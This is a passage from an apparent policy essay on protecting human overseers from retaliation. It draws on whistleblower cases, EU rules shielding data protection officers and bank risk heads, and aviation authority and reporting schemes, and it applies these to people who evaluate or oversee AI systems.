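Trevor Murray's case against UBS depended on what "contributing factor" means. He wrote research reports for clients on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and regulations required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. Like an AI evaluator, he was supposed to give an independent judgement that could hurt his employer's business.

In December 2011 and January 2012, Murray told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong performance review. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012. It said he was one of thousands who lost their jobs after a $2.3 billion trading loss in London, as Stempel and Luthi report in *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur*.

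Murray won at trial. UBS appealed, arguing that he should have had to prove "retaliatory intent", and the appeals court agreed. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. A whistleblower does not have to show that the employer bore ill will (Justia, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2024). A manager who likes the evaluator would still be liable for dismissing her only because the product team is tired of her failed tests.

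UBS and its supporters warned that innocent employers would be held liable for legitimate decisions. The Court answered that employers already have a defence if they would have made the same decision about an otherwise identical employee who had not made the report. For the AI developer, the comparison is with an evaluator who missed the same deadlines but whose model passed the test. The Court accepted that this framework protects employers less than some other frameworks do, and said Congress had designed it that way.

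In February 2025 the Second Circuit again vacated the verdict for Murray, by two votes to one, because of the wording of a jury instruction. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court held that this was too broad because a contributing factor must actually help to cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report has affected how the company carries out the dismissal, but it may not have been a reason for it.

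That distinction is sound but seems unlikely to decide many cases, since few jurors would find a company liable just because it called its lawyers. The stricter definition probably matters most when a worker has little evidence beyond timing. The appeals court contrasted Murray's statute with the one for federal employees, who can establish a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. Under that rule, the evaluator's three-week gap would be enough to shift the burden to her employer.

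Murray asked the Supreme Court to review the new, narrower definition. In his petition (U.S. Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities*, 2025), he counted eight federal appeals courts that used the broader one. The Court declined on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the meaning of the phrase still varies by region. The narrower definition binds federal courts in New York, while the appeals court that covers California has used the broader one.

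In February 2026 a judge ordered a full retrial of a whistleblower's case against UBS (Jarvis, 2026, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*). The following month, 14 years after UBS dismissed him, the two sides agreed in principle to settle.

### What a successful claim is worth

If the evaluator wins after 18 months out of work, her basic back pay is 1.5 × $200,000, or $300,000. The Senate's AI whistleblower bill would double this to $600,000 and add interest.

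The amount is often lower because courts and agencies normally subtract what the worker earned elsewhere. If she found a job paying $150,000 a year after six months, she would have lost $100,000 in the first six months and $50,000 over the following year. Her back pay would be $150,000, or $300,000 if doubled. An evaluator who finds another job quickly has a smaller claim, and may have difficulty getting a lawyer to take it.

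Legal costs can exceed the award. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Murray's jury awarded him $903,300 and the court added $1.77 million, almost twice as much, for his legal bills, before the appeals court set both aside. Few people could spend that much in the hope of recovering $300,000, so a rule that makes a losing employer pay the other side's legal bills may be worth more to a worker than doubled back pay.

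Reinstatement is also a weaker remedy than it seems, because a company can restore an evaluator's salary and title but still exclude her from the meetings where it decides what to test. Someone who has fought her employer for two years may not want to return.

### When reporting is the job

The evaluator's employer pays her to report failed tests, so her report is duty speech, which some laws protect less or not at all.

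The best-known case is Garcetti v. Ceballos, decided by the Supreme Court in 2006. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because he thought a search warrant rested on false statements. He said his superiors retaliated by reassigning him and denying him a promotion. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The majority thought employers must be free to evaluate work they have commissioned. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors.

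Garcetti concerns the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private companies. It weakens the position of a caseworker at a state benefits agency or a nurse at a county hospital, although either may still have a claim under a statute. It does not affect an evaluator at a private developer, who never had a First Amendment claim against her employer.

Courts have also disagreed about whether statutes protect duty speech. In 1984, two federal appeals courts ruled on claims by quality-control inspectors at nuclear construction sites, who had been hired to report defects and said they had lost their jobs for doing so internally. In Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, the court protected an inspector in Washington State, reasoning that inspectors have to be able to identify safety problems without fear of dismissal. In Brown & Root v. Donovan, which involved an inspector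 in Texas, the court held that the same statute did not cover a purely internal report. Congress resolved the disagreement in 1992 by amending the statute to cover reports to an employer.

Some federal employees still face a harder test when they report wrongdoing as part of their job. *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Duty Bound and Government*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that people whose job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove "actual retaliation" to the courts and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Other federal whistleblowers need only show that their report was a contributing factor in the action taken against them. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, says that the board recently extended the harder test to all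 employees whose job descriptions let them act on problems they discover. If he is right, the test could cover someone at a federal agency whose job is to correct an AI system's errors.

In March 2026, Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to give these employees the contributing-factor test.

If an evaluator reports a failed test every other week, any dismissal will come within two weeks of a protected report, so the timing is not evidence of the cause. This is a reasonable argument for treating duty speech differently, but a tribunal can take it into account without changing the legal test. It can ask whether the last report differed from the others, perhaps because it threatened to delay a launch or because the evaluator's manager asked her to soften it. A harder test makes retaliation more difficult to prove even when such evidence exists.

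SB 53 avoids the problem of courts excluding reports made as part of an employee's job, because it covers only staff who deal with certain risks. Reporting risks is part of their job, so excluding those reports would leave SB 53's whistleblower section with almost nothing to protect. Section 1102.5 explicitly protects reports of illegality whether or not reporting is part of the employee's duties.

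Under SB 53, a routine result may not look like a report of danger. If the evaluator files a spreadsheet showing that the model exceeded a threshold, the company could say that she reported data but raised no concern. Her claim would be stronger if she had added a sentence explaining what harm she feared and why.

### What happens to complaints

Recent US figures are scarce. As of May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page was fiscal 2023. OSHA completed 3,649 retaliation cases in fiscal 2023, including 66 under the aviation law and 114 under the finance law that Murray used. About 74% arose under the general workplace safety law, which gives workers only 30 days to complain and does not let them sue if the department declines to act. The overall results therefore mostly reflect a weaker law than the one the AI bills would copy.

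Of 3,271 retaliation complaints decided in 2014, OSHA dismissed 51% and workers withdrew 22%, according to Safety News Alert. About 23% were settled. OSHA found merit in only 2%, and the rest moved to federal court.

The success rate in these figures depends on what is counted. It is 2% if settlements are not counted as successes, about 25% if they are, and about 33% if withdrawn complaints and those that moved to court are also excluded from the total. None of these rates measures what the workers received, since a settlement might be a year's pay or just a neutral reference.

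Complaints also take longer than the statutory timetable suggests. An undated Bloomberg Law article reported that complaints had risen over five years while the number of investigators fell, so workers waited longer for decisions. A budget proposal for fiscal 2027 could cause more disruption. Under it, OSHA would keep 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle claims under the workplace safety law, JD Supra reports. The investigators for the other laws would apparently move elsewhere in the department. These figures imply a current staff of about 113, each completing roughly 32 cases a year at the 2023 rate. A case about whether a failed AI evaluation indicated a real danger would probably need more time than that caseload allows.

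Results in other countries also look poor. *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, a 2021 study by Feinstein, Devine and colleagues published by the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, examined court cases under the whistleblower laws of 38 countries. The Dissenter's *Throughout The World, Very Few 'Legally Successful' Whistleblowers Are Made Whole* reports that success rates were low and that even people who won rarely recovered what they had lost. The study rated American whistleblower rights as fairly sophisticated but found gaps, including weak protection for people outside the workplace. That gap would affect an outside tester who loses access to a developer's model.

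### Careers and the decision to report

Research on whistleblowers' careers is discouraging, but it mostly concerns people who became publicly known. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had revealed a fraud and whom the researchers could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

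These whistleblowers exposed major frauds at the top of their companies, so an evaluator who reports one failed test probably faces a much smaller risk. The figure is also based on the whistleblowers' own accounts. It leaves out people who reported a problem internally, saw the company fix it and kept their jobs, since their cases never became scandals.

The same study offers some evidence that money encourages reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government is often the victim of healthcare fraud, and the federal False Claims Act lets a private person sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that rewards caused the difference. But Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*,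 studied the effects of court rulings that changed the incentives under this law and found that stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. A larger share of cases also ended in settlement, which suggests that the extra lawsuits were not just speculative.

Whistleblower rewards of this kind would be hard to apply to AI safety. They come from money that the government recovers, and an evaluator who prevents a dangerous release may leave nothing to recover.

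There is less evidence on whether protection from retaliation increases reporting. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides indirect evidence. It found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety after American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. This suggests that fear of dismissal keeps some people quiet. But unemployment benefits arrive within weeks and do not depend on proving anyone's motive. A right to sue might have much less effect, especially on people who know how long Murray's case took.

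### Why a low success rate does not measure deterrence

Employers tend to settle the claims they expect to lose, so the claims that reach a decision are disproportionately weak. Workers also file some weak claims, because a person who has just lost a job may sincerely blame a report they recently made when the employer had other reasons.

Suppose workers file 100 claims, 40 strong and 60 weak. Employers settle 30 of the strong ones. Eight of the other 10 strong claims win, as do three of the weak ones. The published success rate is 11 out of 70, or about 16%, although 41 workers receive something.

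Now suppose that a new law deters half of the dismissals that would produce a strong claim, leaving 20 strong claims. Employers settle 15 of them, and four of the other five win. Three of the 60 weak claims win, as before. The success rate falls to seven out of 65, or about 11%, even though the law has saved 20 people's jobs.

A low success rate can also mean that tribunals are hostile or the burden of proof is too heavy, and the rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Workers who hear about a low rate may also keep quiet as a result. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare how often employers punish people who report, and how often people report, before and after a change in the law.

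## Data protection officers and bank risk heads: posts protected from dismissal

Legislators can avoid some of the difficulty of proving retaliation by protecting whoever holds a particular post. The EU does this for data protection officers, who check that an organisation handles personal data lawfully, and for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit at banks. The employer knows from the day it appoints them that they are protected. Criticism they make as part of their work is also covered, because the law protects them in the job of finding fault.

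### What the GDPR gives a data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in organisations whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive information, such as health records. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor.

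The main protections are in the third paragraph of *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*. The organisation must not instruct the officer on how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Suppose a hospital wants to train sepsis software on its patients' records, and its data protection officer concludes that this would be unlawful. Under Article 38(3) of the GDPR, nobody may order her to change her conclusion or cut her bonus because of it, and she can take the matter to the chief executive without going through the manager who wants the software. These protections do not depend on her advice being correct, but the hospital may still reject it and go ahead.

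She would have more trouble if the hospital abolished her job six months later and called it a reorganisation. The GDPR forbids dismissing data protection officers *for performing* their tasks, so she would again have to argue about her employer's motive.

German law largely removes that argument. An employer that must appoint a data protection officer can remove her from the post, or end her employment, only for just cause. Just cause means facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep her even until her notice period ends. The employer must act within two weeks of learning those facts. Her employment stays protected for a year after she leaves the post.

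### Leistritz and the limits on national protection

Leistritz AG, a German company, made a woman identified as LH its head of legal affairs on 15 January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. On 13 July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource both functions. She was two days short of six months' service, so Germany's general statute on unfair dismissal did not protect her. The courts nevertheless held the notice invalid because a reorganisation was not just cause, and they did not have to decide whether the company disliked her advice.

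Leistritz appealed, and the Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether national law could be this strict. A minority of German legal writers thought it could not, partly because the rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that member states may protect data protection officers against dismissals unrelated to their tasks. The GDPR protects officers so that they can work independently, and it leaves the rest of the employment relationship to other law. But member states may not force an employer to keep an officer who no longer has the professional qualities for the post or does not perform its tasks in accordance with the GDPR. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for LH, the officer, two months later.

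Under the ruling, the GDPR's own protection covers any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts her at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, whether she is an employee or a contractor.

Liechtenstein, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, has a similar rule for officers at public bodies. Written observations in a case involving the University of Liechtenstein (2025) describe how the country's constitutional court set aside as arbitrary a Supreme Court decision on an officer's dismissal. The dispute later reached the EFTA Court, so even an officer with express protection can evidently spend years in litigation.

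### X-FAB Dresden and conflicting duties

The second German case concerned FC, who had worked for the company X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia. X-FAB argued that being data protection officer conflicted with chairing the works council. The lower courts sided with FC.

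In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU again accepted the strict German rule but added another limit. National law must not keep an officer in post who can no longer act independently because of a conflict of interests. Such a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions.

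The CJEU left the German courts to apply this test to FC's two roles, and in June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB. It reasoned that a works council decides which personal data to request from the employer and how to use them, so its chair typically cannot also be the data protection officer.

An employer might try to remove an unwelcome data protection officer by giving them some decisions over data and then citing the resulting conflict of interest. That should usually fail, since Article 38(6) makes the employer responsible for preventing such conflicts, but neither judgment deals with a conflict created on purpose.

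### What regulators have found

National authorities across Europe questioned organisations and their data protection officers in 2023. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, published the results in its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). Most officers who answered said they received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct line to top management. The survey probably understates the problem, because an officer under pressure may be reluctant to admit it in a questionnaire that her employer might read.

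The best-known fines concern data protection officers with conflicting duties. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a €525,000 fine against a company in an online retail group. The company's officer was also managing director of two firms that processed data for it, so he was supervising decisions he had made himself.

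Fines for punishing an officer over her advice seem to be much rarer than fines for conflicts of duties. The number of fines is a poor measure of how often such punishment happens. An authority can spot a conflict of duties on an organisation chart, but it will learn about a cancelled bonus only if somebody complains, and an officer who still works there has good reason not to.

### Board approval at banks

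Banking law controls who may decide to remove someone. Since 2013 an EU directive has required a bank to get the consent of its "management body in its supervisory function" before removing its head of risk management. The phrase refers to the directors who oversee the executives, such as the supervisory board of a German bank or the non-executive directors of a British one. The original rule covered only the head of risk management.

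The European Parliament and Council's amending *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, generally from 11 January 2026. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the rule is now in Article 76(6). The heads of risk, compliance and internal audit must all be independent senior managers who can report directly to the supervising directors and warn them about risks. A small bank may combine the risk or compliance post with other work if there is no conflict of interest, but it may not do so with the internal audit post.

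Under Article 76(6), a bank's chief executive can't dismiss the head of risk without the approval of the supervising directors. But the article doesn't list acceptable reasons for dismissal, so the directors could approve one for a bad reason. It also doesn't mention lesser penalties, such as a smaller bonus.

The protections apply quite differently to the same events. In this table, the officer is an employee whom the law requires the organisation to appoint. German officers also have the GDPR's protection.

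| What the employer does | GDPR Article 38(3) | German just-cause rule | EU bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses her because of her advice | Unlawful | Unlawful | Needs board approval |
| Outsources her job for genuine business reasons | Lawful | Usually unlawful | Needs board approval |
| Removes her because she can no longer do the job | Lawful | Lawful if serious enough | Needs board approval |
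| Cuts her bonus because of her advice | Unlawful | Not covered | Not covered |

### Paul Moore at HBOS

The EU bank rule did not exist when Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job. According to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, he oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, and reported to the finance director. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, quoted in StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, he compared himself to "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". He said he had told the board to slow down.

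Moore says the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him after he presented critical research to the audit committee and the board. The Herald dates this to November 2004, though other accounts put it slightly later. Crosby said the job had become redundant. Moore replied that this was impossible, because the regulator required every bank to have someone in his role. His reply isn't conclusive, since a bank can give a required function to someone else in a reorganisation, as Leistritz tried to do. HBOS said the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it was a poor choice to judge whether the bank had ignored warnings.

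HBOS failed in October 2008 and needed public money and a takeover by Lloyds TSB to survive. Crosby resigned from the FSA's board when Moore's allegations became public in February 2009.

In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that the weaknesses of the bank's risk function were "a matter of design, not accident", as quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*. The commission found that the function had low status, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience of risk work and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. It held Crosby responsible for the design.

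The FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA, reached similar conclusions in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). Changes of staff and structure had made the group risk function less effective, and there was some evidence that internal auditors had raised their ratings of a business because it promised to improve. The FSA had relied heavily on the bank's managers and control functions, so a weak risk function also left the regulator poorly informed.

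These findings confirm much of Moore's criticism but don't show why Crosby removed him. The journalist Ian Fraser links the dismissal to the commission's comments on the decline of the risk function. That is plausible, but the comments cover the whole function over several years.

Keeping Moore also probably would not have saved HBOS. His best-known review concerned sales practices in the retail division. The FCA and PRA report that HBOS recognised £52.6 billion of losses on loans and securities between 2008 and 2011, including £37.4 billion (71%) from its corporate and international divisions. The retail division lost £6.6 billion, about 3% of its loans.

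The current, extended EU rule would probably cover someone in his position. The 2013 version might not have covered him, because his job was closer to compliance than to risk management as a whole. The British version, in the PRA Rulebook's *Risk Committee* rules as they stood in 2016, also names only the head of risk management.

Even then, Crosby would have needed only the approval of the non-executive directors. Only one of the 12 who served between 2005 and 2008 had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. The FCA and PRA found that the board failed to challenge executives effectively, so it would quite likely have approved the dismissal. But the directors would have had to formally decide whether to dismiss a man who had just warned them, and at least one might have asked him for his account.

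### What protected posts cost

Protection from dismissal can protect officers who are bad at the job. The CJEU's limits address this in principle, but in practice an officer can be slow, timid or out of date without doing anything that would justify dismissal without notice. German courts may have to interpret just cause more broadly when incompetence makes an officer unable to do the job, because EU law does not let national protection keep such an officer in the post. Until they do, an employer that tries to dismiss a mediocre officer faces an expensive lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

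Strong protection also gives employers a reason to appoint someone who will not cause trouble, and both the GDPR and the bank rule leave the choice of candidate to them. If HBOS's later risk directors were hoping for promotion to the divisions they were supposed to challenge, the bank did not need to dismiss them to keep them quiet. A ban on dismissal does not remove that incentive. Barring the officer from moving to a business division for some years might, but it would also put off good candidates.

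Employers can avoid the strictest protection by hiring a contractor. The lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* that the German just-cause rule does not cover external officers. The GDPR's ban on penalties does cover them, but an external officer on a one-year contract may find it hard to prove that the client let the contract expire because of her advice. Leistritz lost because it outsourced the work after appointing an employee, and it would have had much more freedom if it had used a contractor from the start.

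The most important limitation for AI is that the independence of these posts does not include the power to stop anything. A data protection officer informs, advises and monitors. Bank risk heads have somewhat more influence, since the EU directive requires the risk function to take an active part in all material risk management decisions, but it gives them no general veto. An organisation can comply fully with either law while ignoring everything the officer or risk head recommends.

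### A protected post for AI oversight

These rules would suit a designated AI officer, a senior person who monitors how a hospital or benefits agency uses its AI systems, much better than a nurse who decides whether to act on an alert. A hospital might have one such officer and hundreds of nurses. Requiring just cause to dismiss the officer would be a modest burden, but extending that rule to every nurse who uses the software would in effect rewrite employment law for most ward staff.

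Under the reasoning in X-FAB, someone who decides how the hospital uses its sepsis software should not also review that use independently. A nurse who overrides an alert makes a decision about the patient's care, and others may legitimately review it. The EU's Platform Work Directive does protect people who make individual override decisions, in wording close to Article 38(3). The CJEU's limits for data protection officers would suit them too. Their employer could not remove them for doing the job, but could do so if they were unable to do it or failed to do it.

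Direct access to the board would be the easiest feature to copy. With it, someone at naviHealth could have reported that staff were following a length-of-stay target against their own judgement, without going through the managers who set the target. The ban on penalties would also be easy to copy, and an officer could rely on it even if the danger she reported involved no breach of the law. She could use either feature without having to prove that she was a whistleblower.

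Requiring approval before removal is worth copying only if the person who gives it is independent. The EU's own institutions protect their data protection officers more strongly than banks protect their risk heads. They appoint these officers for three to five years and can dismiss one only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside authority. A hospital's AI officer could be protected in the same way by requiring the health regulator's consent. The regulator would then learn of a dispute before the officer left, which could have helped the FSA in Moore's case. It would also need staff who could judge whether the officer was doing the job badly or was just inconvenient to the hospital.

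Proposals for AI have so far borrowed more from banks' organisational structure than from their rules on dismissal. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues for auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority but does not create an officer protected from dismissal. No published proposal seems to combine a designated AI overseer, just cause for dismissal and outside consent to removal.

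Such a proposal would still have to specify what happens when the officer objects and the organisation disagrees. One option short of a veto is to let the officer pause the hospital's use of the software for a few days while its board considers the objection and answers in writing. This would fit the rule on conflicting duties better than a permanent veto, because the officer would not be determining how the hospital used the software. A pause would be bad for patients if the software was helping them, so the power would need a time limit and probably a minimum level of evidence.

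## How aviation protects pilots and certification engineers

Aviation gives some overseers more power than a data protection officer or a bank's head of risk, who can warn an organisation but usually cannot stop it. An airline captain can turn a flight back without asking anyone, and an engineer on Boeing's payroll can withhold an approval that an aircraft legally needs. Aviation also has a reporting system that encourages people to admit their own mistakes.

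### The captain's final authority

Section 91.3 of the American flight rules, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any rule in that part of the code as far as the emergency requires. According to the *AIM* (2015), a pilot manual from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), she must tell air traffic control as soon as possible if she departs from a clearance. The FAA can also ask her for a written report afterwards.

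In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left LaGuardia airport in New York. Controllers offered Captain Chesley Sullenberger a runway, but he judged that he could not reach one and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. Investigators later had pilots repeat the flight in simulators. Some who turned back at once reached a runway, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and choose a response ended in a crash. The investigators judged Sullenberger's decision by what he could have known and done at the time, and accepted it.

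The captain's authority works partly because it belongs to one named person. Before departure, an American airline captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing the flight. In the air, the captain alone decides, so nobody can outvote her or claim afterwards that she needed permission.

A pilot also holds a licence that the airline did not issue and cannot revoke, so if the airline dismisses her, she may still fly for another one. The FAA can suspend the licence if she invents an emergency or causes one through carelessness, which gives other people some reason to trust that she will not use her emergency authority lightly.

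Finally, the pilot has information that managers on the ground lack, and often has no time to consult them. She would also die in a crash, which removes most doubts about her motives. A ward nurse is in a fairly similar position, with the patient in front of her and little time. But an evaluator with three weeks to test an AI model has time to consult managers, who can reasonably ask to discuss the result before anyone acts on it.

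Section 91.3 doesn't forbid an airline from punishing a captain for diverting a flight. She would have to rely on her union contract or the aviation whistleblower procedure for protection. The effect of the captain's authority is also hard to measure, because international rules give it to captains everywhere, leaving no comparison group.

A captain's final authority can make it harder for the rest of the crew to object. In 1977, at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another aircraft had left the runway, and the captain dismissed the question. It had not, and the collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen.

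Pilots also can't use this authority well if they don't know what the aircraft is doing. Boeing's 737 MAX had a software system, MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing officials told the FAA at least twice that MCAS did not need to appear in the flight manual or in pilot training, according to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, who led the congressional investigation. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, had the authority to override MCAS, but nobody had told them it existed.

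### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

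The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts them from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, dispatchers and anyone else involved in flying. It has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 arriving each year in recent years.

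The reporter puts her name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts may call her to clarify what happened. They then send back the strip, stamped with the date, which is her only proof of filing. Before adding a report to the public database, they remove the names of people and airlines and make dates and other details that might identify her less specific. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of those with the name attached.

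Pilots also benefit personally from filing a report. Suppose a pilot drifts 400 feet from her assigned altitude and the FAA notices on radar. The FAA cannot use her report against her, and if she filed it within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it, the agency will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, though it can still record that she broke the rule. This waiver of penalties does not apply if she acted deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident or showed that she was unfit to fly, or if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years.

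This immunity binds the FAA but not her employer. Some airlines and manufacturers have separate agreements with their unions and the FAA that let staff report errors internally, usually without punishment.

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report certain serious events within 72 hours, and provides a voluntary channel for other events. It is based on "just culture", which means not punishing front-line staff for decisions that fit their experience and training, while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then write down how it will apply these principles.

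The EU gives weaker protection than the United States in one respect. EU member states must generally refrain from proceedings over an unintentional breach only if they learned of it solely through a report, and national criminal law still applies. An American pilot keeps her waiver even if the FAA saw the mistake on radar first.

The nurse on the surgical ward who skipped a blood pressure reading before overriding a sepsis alert was probably careless rather than grossly negligent. Under just culture, if she reported the omission, her hospital could retrain her but not use the report to discipline her. Her protection would be less certain if the hospital had found the gap in the patient's record without her report.

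Reports like these are good for showing that a problem exists. If 30 pilots describe the same confusing taxiway sign, the airport should check it. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file. The immunity probably also skews which events they report, since a pilot gains more by reporting an altitude error that radar has recorded than by reporting a hazard nobody would blame her for. If reports double in a year, the cause could be more dangerous flying or pilots' greater trust in NASA.

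Fatal accidents on American airlines have become much rarer since the 1970s, but engines, collision warnings and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Congress has allowed the government to delegate aircraft certification since the 1920s, and in 2005 the FAA expanded its scheme for delegating this work to organisations. A company with this permission forms a unit of its own staff, who inspect aircraft, witness tests, approve designs and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had this permission since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the expert panel report *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, 2024).

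When a member performs a delegated task, she is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, although Boeing pays her salary. If she finds that a 737 does not meet the rules, she must refuse to sign, no matter how late the delivery is.

A Boeing engineer who certifies her employer's aircraft on the government's behalf is the closest parallel to a safety evaluator employed by the AI developer whose model she tests. Both arrangements exist for similar reasons. The company's engineers know the product best, and the government would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. The main difference is that the Boeing engineer's refusal to certify has legal force.

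### Pressure before the 2020 law

In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to DeFazio and Larsen. In June 2018, a supervisor on the 737 MAX assembly line warned senior managers about schedule pressure. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed four months later and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators focused on the design of MCAS rather than on assembly, so the supervisor had not predicted the crashes, but he and the survey respondents described a company where deadlines put heavy pressure on safety work.

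The FAA also brought two cases over Boeing's South Carolina plant. In August 2020 it proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that managers had pressured or interfered with staff who worked on the FAA's behalf (FAA (2020)). Some of these staff had reported to managers outside the approved structure for almost two years. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the second case concerned an inspection of a 787-9 in February 2020, and that the FAA believed the staff had done their job properly despite the pressure. Some overseers evidently withstand pressure, and an aircraft can be sound even when its inspector was pressured.

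Boeing settled both cases for $1,217,854 under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), signed in February 2021. The FAA had also accused Boeing of retaliating against a unit manager for reporting undue pressure, but it dropped that allegation after reviewing the evidence again and reduced the penalty by $33,333. So even with investigators and access to the company, the FAA could support a charge of pressure but not one of retaliation. The reduction suggests that the FAA valued the retaliation charge at only about 3% of the penalty in that case.

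### The ban on interference

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Its provision *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (49 U.S.C. § 44742) makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally, and unit members must promptly report interference. The act also gave the FAA the power to approve new unit members, so Boeing no longer has sole control over who joins.

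The U.S. Code defines interference as either duties outside the delegated work that conflict with it, or "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think were intended as improper influence.

The definition covers a manager who shouts at an engineer to sign. It fits much less well if the manager politely accepts her refusal and gives her a poor rating eight months later, because a rating is hardly blatant and comes too late to influence her decision. The provision gives her no compensation, so she would need the aviation whistleblower procedure to recover lost pay. The ban applies to supervisors, so it seems to leave out a colleague of equal rank who pleads with her to sign.

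The FAA's rules partly fill the last gap by making the company responsible for preventing interference from any source. Since September 2024, the FAA's *N 8100.19* (2024) has required companies to have approved procedures for investigating every report of interference.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The 2020 act also created an expert panel to review Boeing. Over about a year, its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven staff surveys and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so they may have told the panel less. The panel also did not count how many people described each problem.

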